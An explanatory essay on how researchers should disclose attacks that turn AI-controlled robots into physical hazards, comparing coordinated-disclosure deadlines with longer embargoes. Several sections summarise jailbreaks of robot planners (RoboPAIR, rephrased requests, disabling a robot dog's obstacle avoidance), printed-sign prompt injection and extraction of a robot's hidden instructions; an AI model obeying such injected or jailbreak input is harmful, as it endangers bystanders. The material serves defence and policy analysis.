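# Disclosure norms for attacks that turn AI systems into physical hazards

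## How an attack on an AI system becomes a physical danger, and what there is to disclose

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a flaw in a product. Software security has an established form of it called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Until then the flaw is under embargo, meaning that everyone who knows of it agrees not to make it public. The practice developed around programs whose failures mostly cause people to lose data, money or working hours. Companies now also use AI models to steer robots and vehicles, and a flaw in one of these systems can injure people nearby.

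### From a sentence to a movement

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move anything by itself. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts that connect it to motors. When someone gives the robot an order such as "clean the kitchen", the model uses sensor data about the room to plan the steps. A translation layer turns each step into commands that the robot's software accepts, and the motors and grippers carry them out. The sensors then feed the result back so that the model can correct the plan. A vision-language model plans from camera images as well as words. A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, without a written plan.

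Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly with harmful text in mind, and whether a physical action is harmful depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues give the example of an order to move forward, which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Lindahl (2025) reported on tests by King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University in which every model approved at least one command that could seriously hurt someone. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from the person using it. Getting these approvals took no clever attack, so a finder could not have kept this part of the danger secret.

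A harmful plan does nothing unless the robot can run it. Huang and colleagues note that many tricks that work on chatbots fail on robots because the output contains logical errors or commands that do not exist. An attacker therefore needs to know something about the particular machine, chiefly which commands it accepts. That information comes from the robot maker, while the AI company does the refusal training, so more than one party is responsible for the flaw.

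### Where an attacker can get in

One way to attack an AI system is through its model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Someone who jailbreaks a robot is usually its user or has gained possession of it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in what an AI system reads, sees or hears so that the system follows them. It requires less access, since anyone who can put a sign in front of the camera can try it.

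Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how often a printed note can change a robot's plan. They laid one of twenty notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, photographed the scene, and asked three vision-language models for a plan. The plan matched what the attacker wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. No arm moved, and all three models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a robot bought today would behave. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used misleading signs in the same way against drone and driving agents and against a real robotic vehicle.

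This kind of weakness is awkward to repair because the model belongs to its developer, but the robot maker decides what reaches the model and what happens to the plan it returns. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences that a robot maker could add: an instruction to ignore text in the scene, a second check of the plan, and masking any writing before the model gets the image. All three cut the attack's success rate substantially, but they may also interfere with tasks in which the robot has to read labels. Unlike a software patch, such defences make the attack less likely to succeed without removing the weakness.

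An attacker can also take over a robot through its own software and radio links, without attacking the AI. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots from the Chinese maker Unitree that gave complete control and could spread from one robot to the next. In this case the robot maker owns the faulty code, so it has to write new firmware, which somebody then has to install on each machine. A fix is not always available. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Spain's national cyber security agency published an advisory on three serious flaws in the Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, and reported no solution.

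Many robots also depend on a cloud service that the maker runs on its own or rented servers. A mistake there can expose every connected machine at once. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a case in which one company's whole active fleet was open to remote takeover. A fix to the cloud service can also reach every machine at once. After a researcher found that credentials taken from one Shark robot vacuum could command others, the manufacturer corrected the permissions in its cloud service in July 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that owners did not have to do anything.

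The same article gives figures from a new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of 1,134 assessed records, 79.1% describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, without touching the machine. Among the 255 records specific to robots, 49.8% have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for the AI software. Some flaws without such evidence may still have been fixed.

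Attackers can also combine these routes. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a hackers' congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented flaws in the AI agent, radio links and cloud service of one maker's robots. They used a prompt injection to gain full control of a robot's computer, turning a language model problem into an ordinary break-in. Someone who found such a flaw would have reason to report it to both the model's developer and the robot's maker, because each could repair only its own part.

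### RoboPAIR, October 2024

The first well-known case came from the University of Pennsylvania. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presented RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and two other models score the answer, one for harmfulness and one for whether the robot could execute it. The first model then receives the scores and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

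The researchers tested the attack on three systems, chosen to give the attacker different levels of access. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's internal parameters. A grey-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker can only submit requests and observe the outputs. For each system, the researchers drew up seven harmful acts and tried each one five times.

| System | Access | Plain harmful request | Same act, asked again with less context | RoboPAIR |
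|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Dolphins, a self-driving model | White-box | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research robot with a GPT-4o planner | Grey-box | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog using GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The second-to-last column matters more for disclosure than the last one, which made the headlines. Asking again with fewer details worked nearly as well as the automated search, and Robey and colleagues wonder whether programs like theirs are necessary. If they aren't, keeping the algorithm secret would have protected very little.

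The 100% success rates also measure different things. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model wrote a plan for dangerous driving, and no car moved. The Go2 had to carry out the act, but in the bomb task this meant making ordinary movements that would deliver a bomb if one were strapped to its back. A side result is more worrying. The researchers could get the Go2 to turn off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would collide with whatever was in its path.

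Robey and colleagues write that before publication they shared their findings, including a draft of the paper, with "leading AI companies" and with NVIDIA, Clearpath Robotics and Unitree. They thank representatives of the three makers for discussing the work before its release. Wojcik (2024), in the university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, adds that Penn was working with the companies on testing their safety measures. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, asked the three makers for comment and got no reply. The companies were warned privately before publication, but none of these accounts gives the length of the notice, a deadline or a fix, so it is hard to tell whether this was coordinated disclosure in the full sense.

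The team acknowledged that the findings could enable physical harm, and that this argument against publishing is perhaps stronger for robots than for chatbots. They still favoured publishing because the robots could not carry out harmful plans without targeted prompting, and attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access to the robot. They also expected publication to help defenders, because the best chatbot defences had drawn on public collections of jailbreaks.

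### What has happened since

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models in the RoboPAIR work are now several generations old, and none of the three makers seems to have said publicly that it changed a product in response. But the expectation about defences has held up reasonably well. Ravichandran, the second author, went on to lead the work on RoboGuard. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) explains that RoboGuard turns a set of safety rules into formal logic for the current scene and checks the robot's plan against it. Two years after the original paper, in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) were able to run RoboPAIR and other published attacks against six such guardrails in a simulated household.

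In their tests, RoboPAIR led to the harmful outcome in 49.66% of cases on GPT-4o without a guardrail. Much of the difference from 100% is probably due to the agent's clumsiness, since it completed only 64.77% of its safe tasks without a guardrail. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's rate to 29.35%. Another guardrail, RoboSafe, reduced it to 3.38% but also blocked 91% of harmless instructions. The best all-round performer, a version of Llama Guard that checks the text of the instruction, held RoboPAIR to 9.73% and rarely interfered with safe tasks, but another published attack still caused harm in 32.67% of cases. A robot maker that wanted to fix the problem in late 2026 would have had several tools to choose from, but none that fully solved it.

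Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reported a new form of the attack from the Black Hat security conference. A team named BT6 had made a Unitree Go2 behave aggressively through its ordinary camera and microphone, without breaking in or stealing a password. The robot ran on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, newer models meant for robots. One of the reasons for publishing in 2024 now seems weaker, because the attackers then needed access to the robot, or at least to the app that controls it. In BT6's demonstrations, they only needed to be within earshot or in view.

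### Five levels of detail

"Publishing a flaw" can mean releasing very different amounts of information. That information can be divided into five levels, each of which a finder can release or hold back.

1. That a flaw exists. The public learns that someone can make a certain robot do harm, and nothing about how.
2. Its type, for instance a jailbreak, a prompt injection through printed signs, or a Bluetooth service with no password.
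3. The method: how the attack works, in enough detail for a skilled reader to rebuild it.
4. A proof of concept, also called a reproducer, which is working code or input that shows someone can exploit the flaw. For a jailbreak this is the prompt itself.
5. The harmful output, meaning what the system produced under attack, such as a dangerous plan or the sequence of commands that the robot executed.

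Robey and colleagues' paper includes the algorithm, prompts that worked, the systems' answers to them, and a translation of the Go2's confidential built-in instructions, which they had extracted from the robot. Robey announced in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that the code would follow.

How much each step up the list helps an imitator depends on the attack route. For the radio and cloud flaws in Unitree's robots, getting from level 2 to level 4 takes a lot of work. The programme entry for the congress talk, CCC's *Skynet Starter Kit*, mentions hardware inspection, firmware extraction, radio tools and unscrambling deliberately obfuscated code. A finder who discloses only the type of flaw leaves an imitator most of that work to do. Printed signs leave almost none, since a person who knows that notes posing as official orders can work is able to write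 one. Jailbreaks lie somewhere between, and automated search reduces the work they require because it makes rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else, easier.

Level 5 is also different for robots. When a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, the output may be the most dangerous part of the report. A robot's output is often a few ordinary movements that are harmful only if a person is in the way. But that output can also be used as an attack. Robey and colleagues wrote sequences of the Go2's own commands by hand, fed them to the robot inside a jailbreak template, and succeeded in 35 of 35 attempts.

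### Who could be told

The finder may be an academic, a security company or a hobbyist, and is at first the only party with all five levels. The model developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs and outputs for every customer at once. Robey and colleagues doubt that a developer will retrain a large model for one robot, and point out that most robot companies access such a model over the internet and may lack the means to retrain any model. The robot maker controls the firmware, the cloud service and the physical limits on what the robot may do.

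Operators are the people and organisations that run the robots, from households to police forces. They cannot rewrite the software, but they can install updates, take a robot off the network or keep it away from people. The first two levels will often be enough for them to do this. Bystanders, whom the robot may run into, have no contract with anyone and no update to install. Robey and colleagues describe notifying AI companies and manufacturers. They do not mention notifying operators, although they knew that police and soldiers were already using the Go2.

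Two other parties, coordinators and governments, are outside the supply chain. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports to all affected makers and arranges the timing of publication, which is most useful when many companies' products use the same vulnerable model. Governments can issue warnings, as Spain's agency did, and order changes. They also buy robots, and some might prefer to keep a working attack for their own use.

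A finder therefore has to decide which of the five levels to release, to which of these parties, and when.

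## The case for private reporting with a fixed deadline

Supporters of coordinated vulnerability disclosure accept that publication can help attackers. But they think makers fix flaws too slowly when nothing forces them to, and that someone with worse intentions may find the same flaw in the meantime.

### From the report to the advisory

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the maker, or to a coordinator if the maker is hard to reach or the flaw affects several companies. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 24 to 48 hours as the common time for acknowledging a report. The maker then tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the maker writes and tests a fix, sometimes with outside help. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, often suggests a patch itself.

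Other companies may have built the same faulty part into their own products. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes a coordinator who helps warn these "downstream" makers and, if possible, gets them the patch before publication. If a robot runs on another company's language model, the robot maker is downstream of the model's developer.

The flaw usually also gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that an operator who reads two warnings can tell whether they concern the same flaw. Some makers can assign numbers for their own products, and CERT/CC assigns one when no affected maker can or will. The last document is the advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and explains how to get the patch or limit the danger. CERT/CC typically sends a draft to the maker and the finder one to two weeks ahead, and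 they publish on the agreed date. If the maker has never answered, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to alert the downstream makers, and publishes anyway.

None of this binds the finder. CERT/CC decides what appears on its own website, but it tells finders that they own the information and may publish it whenever they wish. The non-disclosure agreements that some AI companies use take that freedom away.

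### How the compromise came about

CERT/CC, founded in 1988, was the first coordinator of this kind, and CyberScoop credits it with pioneering the model. In the years that followed, it took a position between people who wanted to say little or nothing about flaws in public and supporters of full disclosure, who published everything at once, whether or not a patch existed. Supporters of full disclosure used mailing lists such as Bugtraq and sometimes posted working attack code.

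CERT/CC (2000) adopted a compromise on both when to publish and how much to reveal. From 9 October of that year, it would publish reported flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would keep withholding attack code. Of the five levels of detail, the public would get the first two and enough of the third to take precautions.

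CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, and defends it partly as a way to keep finders patient. It argues that without a responsible route to publication, researchers "often feel they have no choice" but to go public to force the maker to act.

### How long makers get

The main deadlines differ by more than a factor of six, partly because they start from different points.

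| Policy | Time allowed | Clock starts | If no fix is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, open to negotiation | First report | CERT/CC normally publishes anyway |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | Report to the maker | Project Zero publishes, or waits up to 14 more days for a promised fix |
| Google Project Zero, when attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | Report to the maker | The shorter deadline applies |
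| linux-distros mailing list | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | First message to the list | The finder must still publish |

CERT/CC's deadline is the most flexible of these. CERT/CC expects to allow more time when the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system, and less when there is evidence of attacks or the threat is especially serious. An attack that can injure people seems to count as especially serious, so a finder who followed this policy might publish a robot flaw sooner than an ordinary one.

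Project Zero is stricter. If the maker ships a fix within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before releasing the technical details. If the maker declines to fix the flaw, the team opens its report to the public. The team made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor design flaws that stayed private for 216 days.

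The linux-distros list gives the companies and volunteer groups that package Linux a short warning before a flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* asks people who find a flaw to report it to the software's developers first, so that a fix is ready to apply when the 14-day embargo begins. The Linux kernel's security team starts its embargoes only when a fix exists, according to a 2023 draft of the kernel's documentation on Patchew. The kernel project has a separate rule for bugs found with AI. The packagers tend to need the time. Three embargoes from early 2026 in Openwall's statistics lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days. Solar Designer (2023), who runs the list, conceded that 14 days may be too short for flaws in processors, and said he had been lucky to receive almost none.

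The list's rules also require the finder to post enough detail on the day of publication for outsiders to fix the flaw, but they let the finder hold back any exploit, ideally for no more than 30 days. A finder with a working robot jailbreak could likewise describe the weakness first and release the prompts later.

### A warning before the details

Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of publicly naming the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, while the rest stays under embargo (Willis, 2025). Willis is mainly concerned about the delay between an upstream company having a fix and downstream makers building it into the products people own. An early notice gives those makers a reason to ask about the fix. He doesn't expect the notice to help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws.

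The trial was still running when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was last updated, on 3 November 2026. Of the flaws reported that year, 57 had closed, half of them within 42 days. Another 44 were open and within the deadline, and six were past it without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so a company may be slow to fix a flaw even when its own team finds it. Project Zero set out to follow fixes all the way to users, but the date on which the first known user's device had protection is listed as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

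An early notice could be more useful for a robot than for the image software that makes up most of Project Zero's list. A warehouse can keep its staff away from a robot until the fix comes, but few people will stop opening pictures because of an unspecified flaw.

### Why makers need a date

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers choose the timing. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, after years of deadlines set by Project Zero, Google's security research team, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. One company responded 40% faster than it had at the start of a seven-year period. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, and few finders have Google's influence. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports at the expense of reports without deadlines.

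The economic argument is that a maker bears the full cost of speeding up a repair but only part of the cost of delay. Suppose that producing a fix in *t* days costs the maker 3600/*t* thousand dollars, because rushing is expensive, and that attacks cost users one thousand dollars for each day without a fix. The combined cost, 3600/*t* + *t*, is lowest at 60 days. But if the maker bears only a quarter of the users' losses, through lost sales and angry customers, it minimises 3600/*t* + *t*/4 and takes 120 days.

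Now a coordinator promises to publish on day 60, and everyone expects publication to quadruple the daily losses. The maker's quarter share would then be a thousand dollars a day, just enough to make releasing the fix on day 60 its cheapest choice. If users install the fix at once, the extra attacks never happen. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows the model in Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which favours a limited period of protection over both permanent secrecy and instant publication.

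In this example, all of the deadline's benefit comes from the threat of publication, which pushes the maker to produce a fix sooner. If the maker can't produce one, publishing on day 60 quadruples users' losses without speeding up a fix. The choice of deadline therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can repair a robot that obeys an attacker's instructions.

Some evidence suggests that publication hurries makers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company, to compare how long patches took before and after flaws became public. On any given day, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Makers also moved faster on flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. These results show the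 effect of actual publication, though, while a deadline is meant to prompt a patch before publication.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to testing the threat. It studies cases in which several companies' products shared a flaw, so any of them could reveal it by releasing a patch. Both direct rivals and companies in unrelated markets affected how quickly a maker patched. Competition for customers could explain the effect of rivals, but it is a poorer explanation for the effect of companies in other markets. Fear of being exposed by another company's patch seems more likely in that case. Robot makers that use the same language model are in a similar position.

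### Whether publication brings attacks

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to measure how disclosure affects attacks. The study counted attempts to exploit 328 flaws, picked at random from a public database, on 14 honeypots in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws became public only during or after that time, so the study could identify in retrospect how often attackers had used them while they were still secret.

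In a simple comparison of changes over time, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. That figure is probably too high, because the table behind it lists a fall in attacks on published flaws, from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average is about 0.25, less than the reported standard error of 0.33. A separate regression, which allowed for lasting differences between individual flaws, estimated the effect at 0.11. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, so all the averages in the study depend heavily on a few popular ones.

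Attackers also learned from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after publication when there was one, presumably because attackers compared the old code with the new. Project Zero has seen the same thing and treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosure. A developer that changes a filter on its own servers gives attackers much less to study, so waiting to publish the details may protect users for longer.

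*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks across more targets, especially in periods when many other flaws were coming out. It did not change the total number of attacks. Earlier attacks still do damage if they come before people have the fix.

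These results support a delay before publishing details, but the size of the effect on robots is unknown. The honeypots mostly caught people scanning the internet for any weak computer and could not capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation. By contrast, someone who wants to misdirect a robot with a printed sign has to go to where the robot is.

### The objection from full disclosure

Advocates of full disclosure reply that attackers may already know about a flaw during an embargo, while users go on trusting the product. The honeypot data offer some support. Flaws that were still secret drew 0.55 attacks per computer per day, slightly more than the 0.45 for published flaws without a patch, though one very busy period accounts for much of the secret flaws' average. The objection is stronger where users can protect themselves without a patch, as a robot's owner usually can by switching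 it off.

CERT/CC responds that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline would not produce fixes much sooner, and that announcing flaws when nobody is known to be exploiting them may not serve public safety. These seem good reasons to withhold technical details, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold the bare warning, which is all the owner needs to switch the robot off. Project Zero's trial gives people that warning and keeps the rest private, which answers much of the objection.

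Others make the opposite objection, that publishing on a deadline when no fix is available puts users in danger. Project Zero responds that this rarely happens, and that its reports usually describe one link in a longer chain of flaws. Anyone able to build the other links could probably have managed without the report. But Project Zero also says that attackers who wait for published flaws prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors. A prompt that makes a robot ignore its safety rules fits that description well. An attacker may have nothing left to build, so this defence of publishing on schedule is weak for jailbreaks.

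### What the norm takes for granted

Reporting with a deadline works best when one identifiable company is responsible for the flaw. The finder then knows whom to tell, and the company knows that the deadline applies to it. A robot's model, firmware and cloud service may come from three companies, each of which can wait for another to act. A coordinator can bring the companies together but can't decide which of them should pay for the repair.

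The company also has to be able to ship a fix, as the maker of the Shark vacuum did by changing the permissions on a cloud service. Filters against jailbreaks and attacks that use printed signs don't fit this pattern, because nobody has settled how far an attack's success rate must fall before the flaw counts as fixed and the 30-day wait can begin.

Once a fix is released, users have to install it. Makers of phones and browsers can push an update to most of their customers within weeks. With robots, someone may have to take each machine out of service to update it, and publishing the attack helps attackers target every machine that has not yet been updated.

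Finally, people who report a flaw privately assume that few others could find it, and they set a deadline because they assume some of those others eventually will. Project Zero explains that fixing a flaw would not be urgent if only the maker and the finder knew of it. The 90-day wait reflects a judgement about how fast rivals and criminals work, made when most of the searching for flaws was done by hand.

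## The case for holding details longer when machines can injure people

Many operators of industrial machinery, vehicles and medical devices think a 90-day disclosure deadline is too short for their equipment. A pump controller or a locomotive may stay in service for decades, operators have to stop it to update its software, and a failure can kill people. A deadline may hurry the manufacturer, but it does not shorten the months or years that operators then need to install the fix. On this view, whoever finds a flaw should keep the details private for much longer, in some cases until operators have replaced the equipment.

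However, a slow repair also gives other people more time to find the same flaw. Whether a long embargo protects anyone depends on what the makers and operators do during it.

### Why repairs take years

Industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes such as power, water, rail and manufacturing, rely on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch valves and motors. A plant that runs day and night may stop only once a year for maintenance, and a faulty update could cause an accident. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), recommends that owners patch as soon as possible but test every update in a development environment first.

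Certification can add to the delay, since the maker of a car, train or medical device may have to show that the changed software still meets safety rules. This reason is sometimes overstated. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has said since 2016 that it generally does not need to review medical device updates in advance if they only improve security.

Installing an update can be harder than developing it. In August 2016 the security company MedSec took its findings about St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's shares and publicized the findings without warning the company. A year later Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, released new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Each patient had to visit a clinic to get the update, and Abbott's experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of the devices would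 stop working altogether, or about 14 if every patient took it. Nobody had reported an attack on a patient, so a doctor could reasonably advise some people to wait.

The slowest repairs involve communication protocols with no authentication, where a device obeys any correctly formatted message without checking who sent it. Patching a single product can't fix this because the sender and the receiver both have to change. A new device that required proof of identity would ignore commands from all the old ones. Operators have to replace the equipment, usually after an industry committee has agreed on a new standard.

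### Keeping a textbook attack secret

The US government tried to keep details of the Aurora generator test secret for the long term. On 4 March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator by remotely operating the circuit breakers that connected it to the grid. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) spent about $2.8 million on the test and considered the flaw significant for utilities, refineries, pipelines and water systems, according to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw*. CNN broadcast a video of the smoking generator later that year, so the public knew that such an attack was possible, but DHS restricted the technical papers to official use.

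Seven years later DHS released many of those papers by mistake. On 17 May 2014, Ainslie (2014), in *Operation Aurora*, asked for records about an unrelated hacking campaign that shared a name with the generator test. SecurityWeek reported that on 3 July the department sent him more than 800 pages about the test instead.

Peterson (2014), who runs the control-system security company Digital Bond, found that most of the pages were repetitive weekly reports. Control Global's *Aurora and DHS* agrees that the vast majority were of little interest but objects to several others. According to Utility Dive, these included the locations of sensitive infrastructure.

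Those locations were probably worth more to an attacker than the method. In Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), the engineer who led the project recalls that anyone who understood the basic physics knew in advance that the generator would break. Power engineers learn the method as students, so keeping it secret can't achieve much. A finder can do more by withholding a list of the places where the method would work, and leaving it out of a publication doesn't weaken the warning.

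The secrecy also made it hard to judge whether anyone was fixing the problem. The body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid had sent utilities warnings in 2007 and 2010, and some had installed protective equipment, but outsiders had little way of knowing how many. Computerworld quotes an argument that overlooks this partial repair, that Aurora was either an expensive demonstration with hyped results or a serious flaw that nobody had addressed in seven years. No publicly known attack has used the method, before or after the release, so the episode is weak evidence of how much danger the papers added.

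### Publishing exploits to force a change

Peterson had already tried the opposite approach with Project Basecamp, which Digital Bond presented in January 2012. Volunteers looked for flaws in PLCs and similar devices from several large makers. The team then released working attacks for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, without first giving the makers time to prepare fixes. Peterson argued that the makers already knew about many of the weaknesses and had chosen not to fix them. He wanted to give plant engineers a demonstration that their managers could not ignore.

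US officials issued alerts within days, and some makers later fixed some of the flaws. The underlying designs changed much more slowly. In June 2022 the security company Forescout published another 56 flaws in products from ten makers of industrial equipment, and attributed them to the same habit of building devices that don't check who is contacting them. Basecamp seems to have led to patches where patches were possible, but to little change where the equipment needed a new design. Meanwhile, every operator faced public attack code for equipment that might stay in service for another ten or twenty years. If publishing only the type of flaw would have prompted the same patches, releasing the attack code was not worth that risk.

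### Withholding one part of a car attack

Two disputes about cars suggest that a finder can hold back a small part of the method and still publish nearly everything else.

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek began reporting flaws in a Jeep's entertainment system to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Five days later, *Wired* published an account of the two men taking control of a Jeep on a highway from miles away. Within three more days, Fiat Chrysler had recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network that connected them had blocked the traffic the attack needed.

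The researchers presented their work that August but withheld the code that rewrote one chip's firmware. That step, which had taken them months, gave them a path from the entertainment system to the brakes and steering. An imitator would have had to repeat that work, and the network had already blocked the remote route to unpatched cars. Nine months of private reporting had given Fiat Chrysler time to write a fix, but the fix was an optional download until publicity led to a recall. The case supports withholding a crucial step while telling the public that the danger exists.

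The second dispute went to court after Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops many cars from starting without the right key. They told the chip's maker in November 2012 and planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen asked the High Court in London to stop them, and in June 2013 the judge granted a temporary injunction, giving the security of millions of cars more weight than academic freedom. The researchers had turned down a proposal to publish without the most sensitive parts. After negotiations, their paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

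The main danger here was theft, but the repair problem was the same as for industrial equipment, because nobody could update the chip in a key remotely. There seems to have been no recall to replace the chips during the two-year delay. Criminals may not have needed the paper, since software containing the secret algorithm had been on sale online since 2009. Newspaper readers around the world also learned from coverage of the lawsuit that the keys had a serious weakness. If cutting one sentence was enough to settle the matter in 2015, a similar cut in 2013 would have protected car owners about as well and avoided the delay.

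### Thirteen years of train brakes

The longest of these delays concerns American freight trains. A device at the end of the train reports the train's condition to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear when the locomotive sends a radio command. The radio protocol has no authentication or encryption, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter can also send the braking command.

In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2025-1727. By then parts of the rail industry had known about the problem for about twenty years. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The chronology below comes mainly from SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* and from Cybersecurity Dive, which both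 rely heavily on Neil Smith, one of the people who found the flaw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A researcher reports the weakness to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), whose committee maintains the protocol |
| 2012 | Smith finds it independently and reports it to DHS |
| 2016 | *Boston Review* publishes an article based on Smith's findings, and the AAR disputes it |
| 2018 | Eric Reuter finds it independently and presents technical details at the DEF CON hacker conference |
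| 2024 | Smith resubmits his findings, this time to CISA |
| 26 February 2025 | CISA reserves a CVE identifier |
| Spring 2025 | The AAR selects a new protocol |
| 10 July 2025 | CISA publishes its advisory |
| 2027 | The earliest that the new systems will be ready, according to Smith |

Smith says the AAR would accept the flaw only if he proved it in the real world rather than in a laboratory. That would have meant interfering with the brakes of a moving train, which he could hardly do safely. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can attack a spare computer and show the maker the result, but someone who reports a physical hazard may never be able to demonstrate it fully. A maker that insists on a full demonstration can therefore put off the repair indefinitely.

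The industry has only partly given its side. Fortune's *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2016) quotes an AAR official named Farmer, who said that no freight train had derailed because of a hacked network and that the railroads shared information with government agencies. Smith says the AAR's director of information security later decided against acting because the devices were at the end of their life. The AAR did not respond to Cybersecurity Dive's request for comment. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, also reports that the AAR largely ignored the 2005 finding.

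#### What the delay bought

The best argument for the delay is that CISA knows of no public attack using the flaw. But Reuter presented technical details to a room full of hackers in 2018, seven years before the advisory, so secrecy cannot explain the lack of attacks after that. Attackers may have had little to gain, or may have found easier ways to disrupt a railway. In 2023 someone in Poland stopped about 20 trains by broadcasting a radio stop command that also needed no authentication.

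The three known discoveries, in 2005, 2012 and 2018, also allow a rough estimate of how the risk of rediscovery grows with the length of an embargo. They came about six and a half years apart. If discoveries happen at random at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With *r* = 1/6.5, that chance is about 4% for a 90-day embargo and 86% for the 13 years between Smith's first report and the advisory. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, and the real chance was probably higher because the estimate leaves out anyone who found the flaw and kept quiet. A slow repair may be a good reason to extend an embargo by some months, but it is a much weaker reason to extend one by a decade.

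The wait did not bring operators a fix. Siemens, which makes some of the affected devices, says no software fix is planned because the flaw is in the protocol. Ondas (2025), the company behind the new protocol, estimates that about 70,000 systems will need an upgrade. If the AAR had begun replacing 6,000 a year in 2012, it would have finished before the advisory came out.

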